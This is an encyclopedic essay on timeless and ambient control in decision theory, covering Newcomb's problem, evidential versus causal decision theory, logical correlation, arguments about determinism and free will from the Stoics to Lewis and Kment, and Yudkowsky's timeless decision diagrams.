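# Timeless and Ambient Control: Deciding Through Logically Correlated Computations

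## The choice problems and the two standard rules

Timeless control is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Its proponents hold that an agent's decision is the output of an abstract computation, and that by choosing this output the agent determines everything that depends on it, such as an earlier prediction or the behaviour of a copy running elsewhere. In Vladimir Nesov's version, ambient control, the agent must infer from definitions what depends on its decision. Both ideas respond to a puzzle from the 1960s in which the two standard rules of rational choice lead to opposite choices.

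### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made its prediction, filled box B or left it empty, and gone away. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time and dollars represent how much the agent values each outcome.

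| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Philosophers call this a dominance argument: if one act is better whatever the state of the world, and the agent cannot affect that state, the agent should perform it. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates the argument by supposing that box B has no back and that a friend can see inside but cannot signal to the agent. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or an empty box, she knows that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both.

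But the track record favors taking only B, since nearly everyone who did so received a million dollars and nearly everyone who took both received a thousand.

### What the two rules compute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcomes are expected to be, given the news that the agent performs the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed it in *The Logic of Decision*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes out the rule for a choice between two acts with two possible states of the world. With the states of box B put in, it reads:

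V(a) = P(full | a) · u(a, full) + P(empty | a) · u(a, empty)

Here a is one of the available acts, and u(a, full) is the utility of performing a when box B is full, given by the dollar figure in the table. P(full | a) is the probability the agent would assign to B being full if she learned that she had performed a. The terms with "empty" are defined the same way. V(a) is the resulting average, and EDT recommends the act with the highest V(a).

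Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever they do not cause. Since nothing the agent does now can cause box B to be full or empty, the probabilities in the formula no longer depend on the act:

U(a) = P(full) · u(a, full) + P(empty) · u(a, empty)

The only change is that P(full) replaces P(full | a). This simple form is valid only when the acts have no causal influence on the states, and here they have none on the contents of box B.

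Take EDT first, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and equally often about two-boxers. Taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the one-box figure under EDT. This is a slip, and they give the right number a few pages later when they do the same sum for their own theory.)

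Under CDT, let f be the probability that box B is full. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × f. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − f), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × f + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever f is, so the agent does not need to estimate how likely box B is to be full.

The rules disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. Let p be the accuracy, again the same for both acts. EDT values one box at $1,000,000 × p and two boxes at $1,001,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 × p, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. EDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

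"Accuracy" has to mean accuracy for each act, though. Suppose 99% of players are one-boxers. A predictor who fills the box every time is then also right 99% of the time, but P(full | a) is 1 for both acts, and an EDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing here only when the chance of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the chance given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

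EDT also cannot evaluate an act that the agent is already certain she will not perform, because the probability conditional on that act is undefined. The rule leaves such acts out of the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who starts out certain that she will two-box will therefore do so, whatever she knows about the predictor.

Some evidentialists go further and deny that EDT, properly applied, recommends one box. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that whatever lets the predictor foresee the choice must work through the agent's own beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows these by introspection, her act gives her no further evidence about the box, P(full | a) becomes the same for both acts, and EDT agrees with CDT. This is the "metatickle" defence. Brian Skyrms tested it by modelling deliberation as a gradual shift towards whichever act currently looks better. In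 his model, the link between act and box weakens as the agent grows surer that she will one-box, and deliberation can reach a point where the two acts tie and stop before she settles on either. In Huttegger's model of deliberation, the defence succeeds more widely, but EDT and CDT can still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 above therefore hold only if the 99% correlation survives the agent's own reflection, which most of the literature on timeless control also assumes.

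### Why the money does not settle it

Both camps agree that one-boxers leave richer, but disagree about whether this counts against CDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if a good predictor chooses to pay people for irrationality, irrational people will get paid, and that this doesn't show which choice is rational.

Yudkowsky replies by separating problems that pay agents for how they decide from problems that pay them for what they decide. One can invent a predictor who rewards only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and losing to them would be no disgrace. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards anybody who takes only B, for any reason or none. (Robert Nozick's original version does not quite fit the description, since his predictor leaves B empty for people expected to toss a coin. Yudkowsky stipulates this away.)

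He adds that CDT itself recommends that an agent bind herself to take only B if she can do so before the prediction, because the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, accepts much of this. His causal reasoner readily wishes she were the kind of person who leaves the $1,000, but still thinks she should take it, given the kind of person she is. The crux seems to be the difference between having a disposition to one-box and the act of one-boxing. The payoffs are good evidence that the disposition is worth having before the predictor looks, but they do not by themselves show that the act is rational once the box is full or empty. To show that, a one-boxer needs an account of what the choice does to the prediction.

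Professional philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,785 who took part in the most recent PhilPapers survey, in 2020, 714 skipped the Newcomb question or said they did not know the issue well enough. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 39.0% of the other 1,071 accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly over 100% because a few people endorsed more than one answer.) Specialists are less divided. According to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes (about 35 people) and 21% favoured one (about 10). This is a clear lean, but the group is small, and the survey question did not cover respondents' reasons, so the results don't show what these specialists think of the computational argument for one-boxing.

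### Causal graphs and interventions

CDT needs some way to represent what causes what. The most worked-out method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For Newcomb's problem the graph has two paths:

Predisposition → Act → Outcome

Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Outcome

Some feature of the agent, labelled her predisposition, influences both what she does and what the predictor expects. The outcome depends on her act and on Box B, but no arrow leads from Act to Box B.

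One way to use such a graph to reason about an act is to treat the act as an observation. Someone who hears that the agent took one box can reason backwards up the arrow to her predisposition, then forwards to the prediction and the box, and conclude that B is probably full. This is ordinary conditional probability, which EDT uses.

The other is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(Act = one box). We set the Act node to "one box" and cut the arrow leading into it, so that the act is no longer evidence about the predisposition. We then recompute everything downstream of Act. This changes Outcome but not Box B, which is not downstream of Act, so the probability that Box B is full stays at f. In this notation, CDT uses P(full | do(a)) where EDT uses P(full | a), and the $1,000 advantage for two-boxing under CDT follows as before.

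CDT recommends taking both boxes only in some problems with a predictor. If the predictor filled Box B after watching the choice, the graph would have an arrow from Act to Box B, and CDT would recommend taking only B, as would every other rule under discussion. Cutting the arrow into Act also gives the sensible answer in medical cases such as the chewing-gum problem, where an act is a symptom of a disease that it does not cause. The complaint against CDT is only that in Newcomb's problem, the cut removes a connection that the agent ought to keep.

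### One computation, two calculators

Arithmetic provides the standard illustration of how an act could be connected to the box without causally influencing it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each compute 6288 + 1048. They may differ in every detail of their circuitry and exchange no signal, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows the same number. The inference could still fail, because a cosmic ray might have flipped a bit.

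The sum is an abstract computation, with one correct output and no location. Each calculator's run is an instantiation of it, a physical process that carries out the computation in a particular place over a fraction of a second. The two displays have a logical correlation, which holds because of what the machines compute and not because either display causes the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are correlated too, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They also argue that calculators' answers can match without a shared history. If humans found a calculator at the far end of the universe, built by an alien species they had never had contact with, they would expect it to get 7336 as well.

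An ordinary causal graph has a node for each display but none for the sum. Intervening on one display, for example by sticking a paper 9 over its last digit, doesn't change the display on the other side of the globe. If the sum itself were different, both displays would have to change. But this is strange to suppose, because 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336.

In Newcomb's problem, the idea is that a sufficiently good predictor runs a model of the agent, whether on paper, in her head or in software. The agent's deliberation and the predictor's model are then two instances of the same computation, or close to it. CDT has the agent intervene on her physical act, which is only one place where the computation's output appears. On the rival view she chooses the output itself, so the prediction varies with her act. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives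 the same figures, but here the agent reaches them by asking what depends on the computation, not by treating her act as evidence.

### How the idea developed

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers as a conflict between maximising expected utility and following dominance. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, and challenged one-boxers to say how this case differs from cases where everybody agrees that the dominant act is right. Gibbard and Harper (1978) set out two rival expected utilities, U and V, and held that there is no such difference. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) added a harder variant in which box B is also transparent, so the agent sees the million before choosing.

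The computational approach developed mostly online. In June 2008, in a post called *Timeless Control*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a choice can determine anything in a world whose whole history is already fixed. He outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in August 2009, and in a 2010 paper he added diagrams with nodes for the outputs of computations. Wei Dai, responding to Yudkowsky's writing on the subject, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in which the agent evaluates its choices using its prior probabilities, without first conditioning on what it has observed. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described agents that search for proofs of what would follow from each of their possible outputs, and Nesov applied the approach to constant programs, whose output their code already fixes.

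In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which restated the common idea for academic philosophers in the notation of causal graphs. According to *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, they invited Dai to be a co-author, but he declined. The paper presented the theory as CDT with logical causes added to the physical ones, whereas he had meant UDT to be much closer to EDT.

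## Separating statements made within time from statements about the whole of time

Proponents of timeless control hold that a choice can settle a prediction made last week without changing the past. Their defence starts from a more familiar worry about how anybody's choice can make a difference to what happens if physics fixes the whole course of history. Yudkowsky took up this worry in *Timeless Control* and returned to it two years later in the last chapter of his paper on TDT. He answers that it mixes two ways of talking. Timeful reasoning takes a standpoint inside time and uses words such as "before", "already" and "change". Timeless reasoning describes the whole structure of events, or a mathematical object, without placing that structure in time.

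### The block universe

The block universe is the universe considered from outside time, with past, present and future as parts of one four-dimensional whole. The usual reason for this view is that, under special relativity, no single "now" covers the entire universe.

Time is one of the dimensions inside such a block, so the block as a whole has no age and has not lasted for any period. It was not there before 7:00 this morning either, since 7:00 this morning is one of its parts. People tend to picture the block lasting while seconds go by, so it seems to have been there, complete, before anyone chose anything. *Timeless Control* objects that those seconds are only the time the person spends picturing it.

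The sentence "the future was determined before I chose" misuses "before", which relates one event to another inside the block. Earlier states and the laws fix later states, but that is a fact about the whole structure and has no date. Giving it a date means imagining an extra event at 6:00 that fixes what the agent will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. Deterministic physics contains no such event. If it did, her choice would make no difference, because the lamp's state at 7:02 would be the same whatever she did at 7:00.

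The same mistake can be drawn as a causal graph with one arrow from Past to Future that bypasses the Present. *Timeless Control* gives two reasons for rejecting this graph. First, physical influence passes through neighbouring places and times, so it doesn't jump from 6:30 to 7:30. Second, nobody can calculate the state of the world at 7:30 from its state at 6:30 without calculating what happens at 7:00, including the agent's deliberation. In the correct graph, the arrows run from Past to Present to Future, so anyone who supposes a different event at 7:00 has to recompute 7:30 as well. The state at 6:30 therefore fixed everything later, and it is also true that if the agent had not dropped her glass at 7:00, the water would not have spilled.

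In the later paper, Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to picturing history as a finished painting. Dabbing paint on the Mona Lisa changes only that spot, so someone with this picture in mind expects that changing one choice would leave the rest of history as it was. He also describes a world where this expectation would be right. An alien Author writes a novel and has living people re-enact it, with hidden machines that push events back on course whenever someone departs from the plot. If Hitler refuses to start the war, the machines alter him or fill another German with dreams of grandeur. Choices make little difference to the plot in that world only because of the machines, and determinism gives us no reason to believe such machines exist.

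### The lamp at 7:02

Something changes when its state at one time differs from its state at another. Suppose a lamp is off at 7:00, someone flips the switch at 7:01, and the lamp is on at 7:02. The lamp has changed, but if we write its two states as separate variables, Lamp(7:00) = off and Lamp(7:02) = on, each variable has only one value. The lamp's state at exactly 7:02 is never off first and on later. This distinction matters because many people who accept the argument so far will still feel that to control the future, one must be able to change it.

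For Lamp(7:02) to change, it would have to be off first and on afterwards. "First" and "afterwards" could not refer to ordinary time, which is 7:02 in both cases, so there would have to be a second time dimension, which *Timeless Control* calls meta-time. The lamp at 7:02 could then be off as of 3:00 meta-time and on as of 3:01 meta-time. But the lamp at 7:02 as of 3:00 meta-time again has only one value. If control meant changing a fully dated state, adding more time dimensions would not make it possible, because the same problem recurs with each one. A fully dated state cannot change in any possible world, deterministic or not, so this impossibility is no evidence that determinism takes control away.

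Yudkowsky supports this with a case about the past. Suppose the future is open, as naive views of free will hold, and at 6:30 someone freely chooses to rescue three toddlers from a burning orphanage. At 7:30 a critic tells her that she deserves no credit because the past is fixed and she can no longer have chosen otherwise. The critic is obviously wrong. Her choice now has a single, unalterable value, but it was still hers. If having a single value doesn't stop a past choice from being hers, it can't by itself stop a future choice from being hers either.

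This answers the objection that the future is fixed, but it is weaker against the objection that *earlier facts* fix it. A believer in an open future can say that the rescuer acted freely because nothing had settled her act by 6:30, and that what became of it afterwards is irrelevant.

### What does change

Yudkowsky suggests that averting a disaster changes the future-in-isolation of some part of the world, which is what we calculate that part would do if nothing outside it interfered. For example, when a rock is halfway down a hill, its future-in-isolation is to roll to the bottom. If a hiker stops it with her boot and walks away, its future-in-isolation is then to stay where it is. The rock has this property at a particular time, so the property can differ between times, just as the lamp's state does. A future-in-isolation need not come true, because someone else may set the rock rolling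 again.

Nothing exists outside the universe to interfere with it, so its future-in-isolation is its future and does not change. A free will that acted on physics from outside would not alter this conclusion, because physics and free will together would form a larger system with its own future.

Yudkowsky thinks that people have something like this in mind when they resolve to change their lives. For example, a lecturer predicts that she won't get tenure if she goes on as she is. She works harder, and a year later she predicts that she will get it. Because her changed prediction is about the future, she feels as though the future itself has changed.

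On this account, control is a relation between two subsystems. If nothing ever alters a subsystem's future-in-isolation, nothing controls it. But a subsystem's neighbours can control it even if its future follows from the laws and the state of the whole universe. For example, the hiker controls the rock even if physics determined long ago that she would stop it.

The account is not a full definition. When an egg falls and breaks, the ground alters its future-in-isolation, and nobody would say that the ground controlled the egg. Yudkowsky mentions this case and says only that there is more to control than change. Self-control is also awkward, because a person who acts only on herself has a constant future-in-isolation. (He suggests that she thinks of herself as altering her future because her prediction of it changes.)

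If physics fixes the decision, then P(decision | physics) equals P(decision | physics, agent). Yudkowsky explains that this is because "physics" already includes the agent. Treating the two as competing causes is a further confusion, which makes the agent seem to have nothing left to contribute. A complete calculation of every atom in an aeroplane would need no separate laws of aerodynamics, yet the wings would still lift the plane.

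He proposes saying that decisions "determine" futures, outcomes or consequences, rather than that they "change" them. A decision can determine an outcome without replacing another outcome that was there first. The table applies the distinction to some common sentences.

| Mixed sentence | Fault | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| "The future is already written." | "Already" gives the whole of history a date inside history. | History includes later events, and some of these depend on our choices. |
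| "The outcome was determined before I chose." | "Before" dates a relation that has no date. | The state at 6:30 and the laws fix the outcome, by way of my choice at 7:00. |
| "If the future is fixed, I can't control it." | This assumes that control means giving one dated state two values in turn. | My choice determines the state at 7:02, which has only one value. |
| "Physics decides what I do, so I don't." | This places the agent outside physics. | My deciding is one of the physical processes that lead to the act. |
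| "Box B is already full or empty, so I can't change what is in it." | "Change" again asks for two values of one dated state. | The contents of box B are not an effect of my choice. |

The last repair leaves the two-boxer as well off as before.

### The idle argument

The worry is much older than modern physics. The Stoics held that fate fixes everything, and their opponents answered with the idle argument. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, points out that "whether or not" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means that the doctor is not necessary for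 recovery, and in the second, that the doctor is not enough.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, argued that if Oedipus is fated to be born to Laius, one can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because the birth and the act that leads to it are fated together, or "co-fated". In another of his examples, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without taking a blow. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because of this prediction, since the forecaster based it on how well he guards himself.

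Chrysippus contrasted co-fated events with "simple" ones, and his own example of a simple one causes trouble. The example is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. The historian David Sedley takes this literally, so that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would have fallen ill or been caught, and died that same day. On this reading, the example is a small-scale version of the Author's world. Susanne Bobzien objects that if some outcomes are fixed in this way and nobody can tell which, a sick man has an excuse for not calling the doctor, since his death may be one of them. Ferreira suggests that "simple" applies to descriptions, not events. Fate never brings about an event apart from its causes, but a vague description can leave the causes out. Read this way, Chrysippus agrees with Yudkowsky that the outcome comes about through the act.

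Diogenianus, an ancient critic, objected that what is fated and what depends on us are as opposed as sweet and bitter. He thought that if a cloak survives because its owner looks after it, then fate did not preserve it. Chrysippus held that the owner's care both depends on the owner and is fated. The two seem to mean different things by "fated". Diogenianus meant what happens whether we want it or not. He was right about the cloak by that definition, but a determinist doesn't have to accept the definition.

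In *On Fate*, Cicero separates two claims that the idle argument conflates. It was always true that Epicurus would die at seventy-two, in the year when Pytharatus held office in Athens. Cicero thinks that people who say such a truth can't become false are only explaining what the words mean, whereas those who bring in an everlasting series of causes take away free will. He also reports the logician Diodorus's view that future truths are as unalterable as past ones, but that this is harder to see with the future. This view is close to Yudkowsky's point about the orphanage. But Yudkowsky also accepts the series of causes, and the lamp example doesn't answer Cicero's objection to it.

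### Lewis on breaking the laws

Peter van Inwagen gave this complaint its best-known modern form, in an argument that does not rely on a misplaced "already". Suppose that the distant past and the laws of nature together entail that an agent keeps her hand on her desk. Van Inwagen argued that she could have raised it only if she could have made the past different or a law false, and that she can do neither.

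David Lewis answered it in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). He distinguished the ability to break a law, through an act that is itself a breach or causes one, from the ability to do something such that, if one did it, some law would have been broken. Nobody has the first ability, but the agent at her desk has the second. If she had raised her hand, some small event contrary to the actual laws would have happened just beforehand, and her act would have followed from that event without causing it.

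This draws on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. In Kment's account of the theory, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, we consider possible worlds that match the actual one until shortly before the act, depart from it through one small "miracle", and obey the actual laws from then on. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about the Mona Lisa. Imagining that an agent chose differently already breaks the law that connects her choice with her earlier state, and he sees no reason to add further breaks to keep the consequences the same.

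So both men let the consequences vary with the choice and leave the earlier history almost unchanged. Yet Lewis took both boxes. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) recounts that he gave the same answer as Gibbard and Harper to the complaint that one-boxers leave richer.

### Why a two-boxer can accept all of this

Yudkowsky believes that the confusion about change is built into the foundations of CDT, because causal theorists tell us to take both boxes on the ground that our decision cannot change the contents of box B. But they can make their case without the word "change". Bourne and Caddick Bourne note that the prediction usually comes before the choice in the story but doesn't have to. The problem only requires that the box's contents not causally depend on the agent's choice. They also argue that one can coherently remain a two-boxer even when a time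 traveller or supernatural source brings news from the future. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price had argued that such news makes it rational to choose as EDT recommends.

Considering the future in isolation doesn't bring the box under the agent's control either. Once the predictor has closed box B and left, the box will stay full or empty whatever the agent chooses. By Yudkowsky's own test, the predictor controlled what went into the box, and the agent does not control its contents now.

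"Determine" may work better than "control", but it has at least two senses here. In one sense, A determines B if A and the laws together fix B. The complete state of a deterministic world at the moment of choice may then determine the past as well as the future, since the fundamental laws, as Yudkowsky notes, keep their form if time, charge and parity are all reversed. In this sense the present state fixes both the prediction and yesterday's weather, but nobody takes that as a reason to try to influence the weather in the past.

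In the other sense, determining something means causing it. *Timeless Control* uses this sense and infers the direction of causation from observation. We find correlations between regions that share a past but no future, but not between regions that share a future but no past. By this criterion, the spilled water is an effect of dropping the glass, but the prediction is not an effect of the choice.

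In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also objects to CDT on the grounds that an intervention on a causal graph comes from outside the graph. A graph of the entire universe would include every experimenter and leave nobody outside to intervene, so he prefers a theory that draws no special boundary around the agent. That preference is reasonable, but a causal theorist can use interventions to compare options without believing that she stands outside nature. Yudkowsky's own theory also has the agent suppose a different value for one node and recompute the others.

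The argument therefore defends our control over ordinary things, such as lamps, rocks and glasses of water, against the claim that determinism rules it out. A one-boxer needs a further argument to show that we also control the prediction.

### Kment: whether facts beyond the agent's control settle her act

Boris Kment thinks determinism itself can supply it. He takes no side on whether determinism is compatible with freedom, but he argues that determinism affects which decision rule an agent should use. His evidence is a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together make it necessary that the agent does not raise her arm. She is certain that determinism is true, and she must choose between two bets on P, taking one by raising her arm and the other by keeping it down.

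| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

P concerns the past and the laws, which she can't influence, so under CDT it has the same probability p for both acts. Raising the arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. Under CDT, raising it is therefore better by $9, whatever p is. But if determinism is true, P holds exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she keeps it down.

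Ahmed says that she should keep it down, and Kment agrees. CDT goes wrong, in his view, by giving weight to a case that she knows to be impossible, in which her arm goes up although the past and the laws ruled it out. He calls a fact "unaffected" if her decision has no causal influence on it. She should hold all such facts fixed, including the laws, and judge each act on the assumption that they leave it possible. (James Joyce, defending CDT on a similar bet, replies that an agent whose act the past has settled is not really choosing, so she should evaluate the bets as if determinism were false. Kment answers that the past might settle her act by settling that she makes a genuine decision.)

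From these two requirements Kment derives a mixture of the standard rules. In simplified notation, the value of an act a is

w · V(a) + (1 − w) · U(a)

where V(a) is its value under EDT on the assumption that unaffected facts settle whether the agent does a, and U(a) is its value under CDT on the assumption that they don't. The weight w is the probability that they settle it, given that they leave a possible. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is certain that such facts settle her choice should take one box, for $990,000 against $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, and thinks box B equally likely to be full or empty, she should take both, for $501,000 against $500,000.

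Few people are certain whether unaffected facts settle their choices. Let d be an agent's probability that they do, and suppose that if they do, they are equally likely to settle her choice either way. When she evaluates an act, she excludes the facts that rule it out, so w = d/(2 − d) for both acts. One-boxing wins when 979,000 · w exceeds 1,000 · (1 − w), which happens when d is above roughly 0.002. On these figures, an agent who gives this kind of determinism even a 1% chance should take one box.

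The main objection to Kment's rule is that its values jump once the unaffected facts fully settle the agent's act. Suppose these facts give one of her two acts a 99.99% chance. Kment's rule then agrees with CDT, and it continues to agree as the chance approaches certainty. Once the facts fully settle the act, the values of one-boxing and two-boxing jump from $500,000 and $501,000 to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump too. As long as both acts remain possible, the assumption that one-boxing is possible gives the agent no information about box B. Once only one act is possible, the same assumption implies that she will one-box, and so that the box is probably full. This explains the jump, but I doubt it will reassure anyone who finds it odd that a chance of one in ten thousand should matter so much.

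Another drawback is that an agent who is certain that facts unaffected by her act determine it must follow EDT's reasoning in every problem. In the chewing-gum problem, she would therefore not chew the gum if the correlation still holds after she reflects on it, even though chewing would benefit her. Yudkowsky wants a theory on which she should chew the gum and also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

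### The extra premise: a shared computation

That requires him to assume, as with the two calculators, that the agent's deliberation and the predictor's model of her carry out the same computation, so that one output determines both the act and the prediction. The computations don't have to match exactly, as long as they give the same output, whether "one box" or "both boxes". Even a good chance that they will is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The act still doesn't cause the prediction, and neither of them changes.

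A causal theorist can grant that the computation is shared and still take both boxes, because she may disagree about what to imagine when she considers an alternative. Yudkowsky imagines an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressing the one-box button for her. She would find box B empty, as she expected, and she holds that this is the right way to imagine taking only box B. Yudkowsky answers that no outside force is at work when she deliberates. If she chose differently, her computation would have a different output, so imagining that choice while keeping the prediction fixed means imagining one computation with two outputs.

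The case for one-boxing thus rests on a factual claim about how the predictor works and a claim about how an agent should imagine her alternatives. Neither follows from the distinction between timeful and timeless statements, but the distinction does remove an objection. If a choice can determine an outcome without changing it, the fact that the prediction was made first is not in itself a reason to say that it can't depend on the choice.

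### Whether timeless physics is needed

*Timeless Control* belongs to a series on quantum physics and follows a post that defends timeless physics, the view that time is not a basic part of reality. Some readers have assumed that the decision theory depends on this view. An obvious objection is that the theory doesn't need timeless physics, and that if it were tied to that view, it would lose the support of anyone who thinks the passage of time is real and obvious from experience.

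The objection seems right. The post says that special relativity is widely thought to suggest a block universe even without timeless physics, and the argument about control doesn't strictly need a block universe either. One commenter protested that in ordinary time the past no longer exists, and that when we speak of the future changing, we mean a change in what is *likely* to happen in a future that doesn't exist yet. This is close to what Yudkowsky calls a change in the future-in-isolation, or in a prediction.

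Someone who believes in an open future can resist part of the argument about the lamp. She can deny that "the lamp is on at 7:02" is true or false at 7:00. Cicero was likewise ready to side with Epicurus and deny that every proposition is true or false, rather than admit that fate governs everything. On this view, the lamp's state at 7:02 goes from unsettled to settled in ordinary time, so there is no regress of meta-times. This makes no difference to decision theory, because the claim that one output determines both the act and the prediction requires only that a computation's output has no date. For example, the fact that 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 has no date, whether or not time flows.

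## Drawing a timeless decision diagram and choosing from it

An agent who accepts that one output determines both her act and the prediction still needs a way to decide what to do. Yudkowsky proposes that she reason from a causal graph that includes this output. He calls the graph a timeless decision diagram. Its nodes represent physical events and the unknown outputs of abstract computations, including the agent's own decision.

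### Why the graph needs nodes for computations

Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both and trusts them to work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a 50% probability. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what one knows.

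Yudkowsky asks which bets she should accept. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186. She might also pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669168. But she shouldn't pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen, because the two calculators will show the same number and these numbers are different.

Using an ordinary causal graph leads to the wrong decision about the last bet. On such a graph, the match can be explained only by a common cause, such as the factory that built both machines. But once someone knows the full state of a common cause, she can learn nothing more about one of its effects by observing another. Statisticians say that the cause "screens off" the effects from each other. The observer has already inspected everything the factory contributed, so the displays are independent on this graph.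 The mismatch would have a probability of 25%, and the bet would be worth $25.

Uncertainty about physical events does behave like this. If two people each roll a die and add the same number from a sealed envelope, one total is evidence about the other until the observer sees that number. With the calculators, however thoroughly she inspects them physically, the connection remains unless she also works out the answer.

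The remedy is to add a node for the output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. An observer can't see this node directly and learns its value only from something that carries out the computation, such as a third calculator or her own arithmetic on paper. Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about the product follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a physical cause, not that the product exists somewhere and acts on the displays.

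He then treats the agent's decision as an output of this kind. Decisions have causes, though Pearl's interventions can make them look uncaused by setting an act from outside the graph. Medical researchers allow for these causes when they assign patients to treatments by tossing a coin, since a doctor's choices might depend on the patients' condition. If the same decision process runs in two places, its output needs a node for the same reason that 678 × 987 does.

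### The procedure

With these additions, an agent can choose as follows.

1. List the physical events that matter and draw the causal arrows between them.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that is now making the decision. The agent doesn't yet know its value.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every instantiation of the computation, such as the agent's own act and a simulation of her.
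4. Set the node to one of its possible outputs and recompute everything that depends on it. Leave the rest as it was.
5. Calculate the expected utility of the result, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for each of the other outputs.
6. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky describes this only in prose. He puts off the formal version because he wants to add further steps, related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. (An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who assumes that she has decided on it.) The paper ends without giving the steps or the algorithm. It specifies what an agent should maximise, but doesn't define the rule precisely enough to prove things about it.

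Someone can accept the first three steps without accepting the last three. The diagram by itself yields only probabilities, and a causal decision theorist could use it to predict what other people will do while still choosing by CDT.

### Newcomb's problem on the diagram

Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem makes the predictor's method explicit. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so other people can copy it exactly. At 7:00 the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy through the whole choice, including a recorded message that they have already filled box B or left it empty. If the copy takes only box B, they put the million in it. At 8:00 the original Andy hears the same message and chooses. The diagram, with the payoff included, has these arrows:

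Andy at 7:00 → Andy's act at 8:00 → Payoff

Andy at 7:00 → Copy's act → Box B → Payoff

Output of Andy's computation → Andy's act at 8:00

Output of Andy's computation → Copy's act

CDT intervenes on Andy's act at 8:00, which cuts the two arrows into it, from his state at 7:00 and from the output of his computation. Those arrows were the only connection between his act and the copy's, so when he supposes that he takes one box, the probability that box B is full does not change. He may therefore be imagining that he takes one box while the copy, running the same computation, takes both.

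TDT intervenes on the output instead. No arrow leads into that node, so the intervention removes no arrows, and the new value determines both the copy's act and Andy's. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", the experimenters leave box B empty and Andy gets $1,000. The computation therefore returns "one box", first in the copy and later in Andy.

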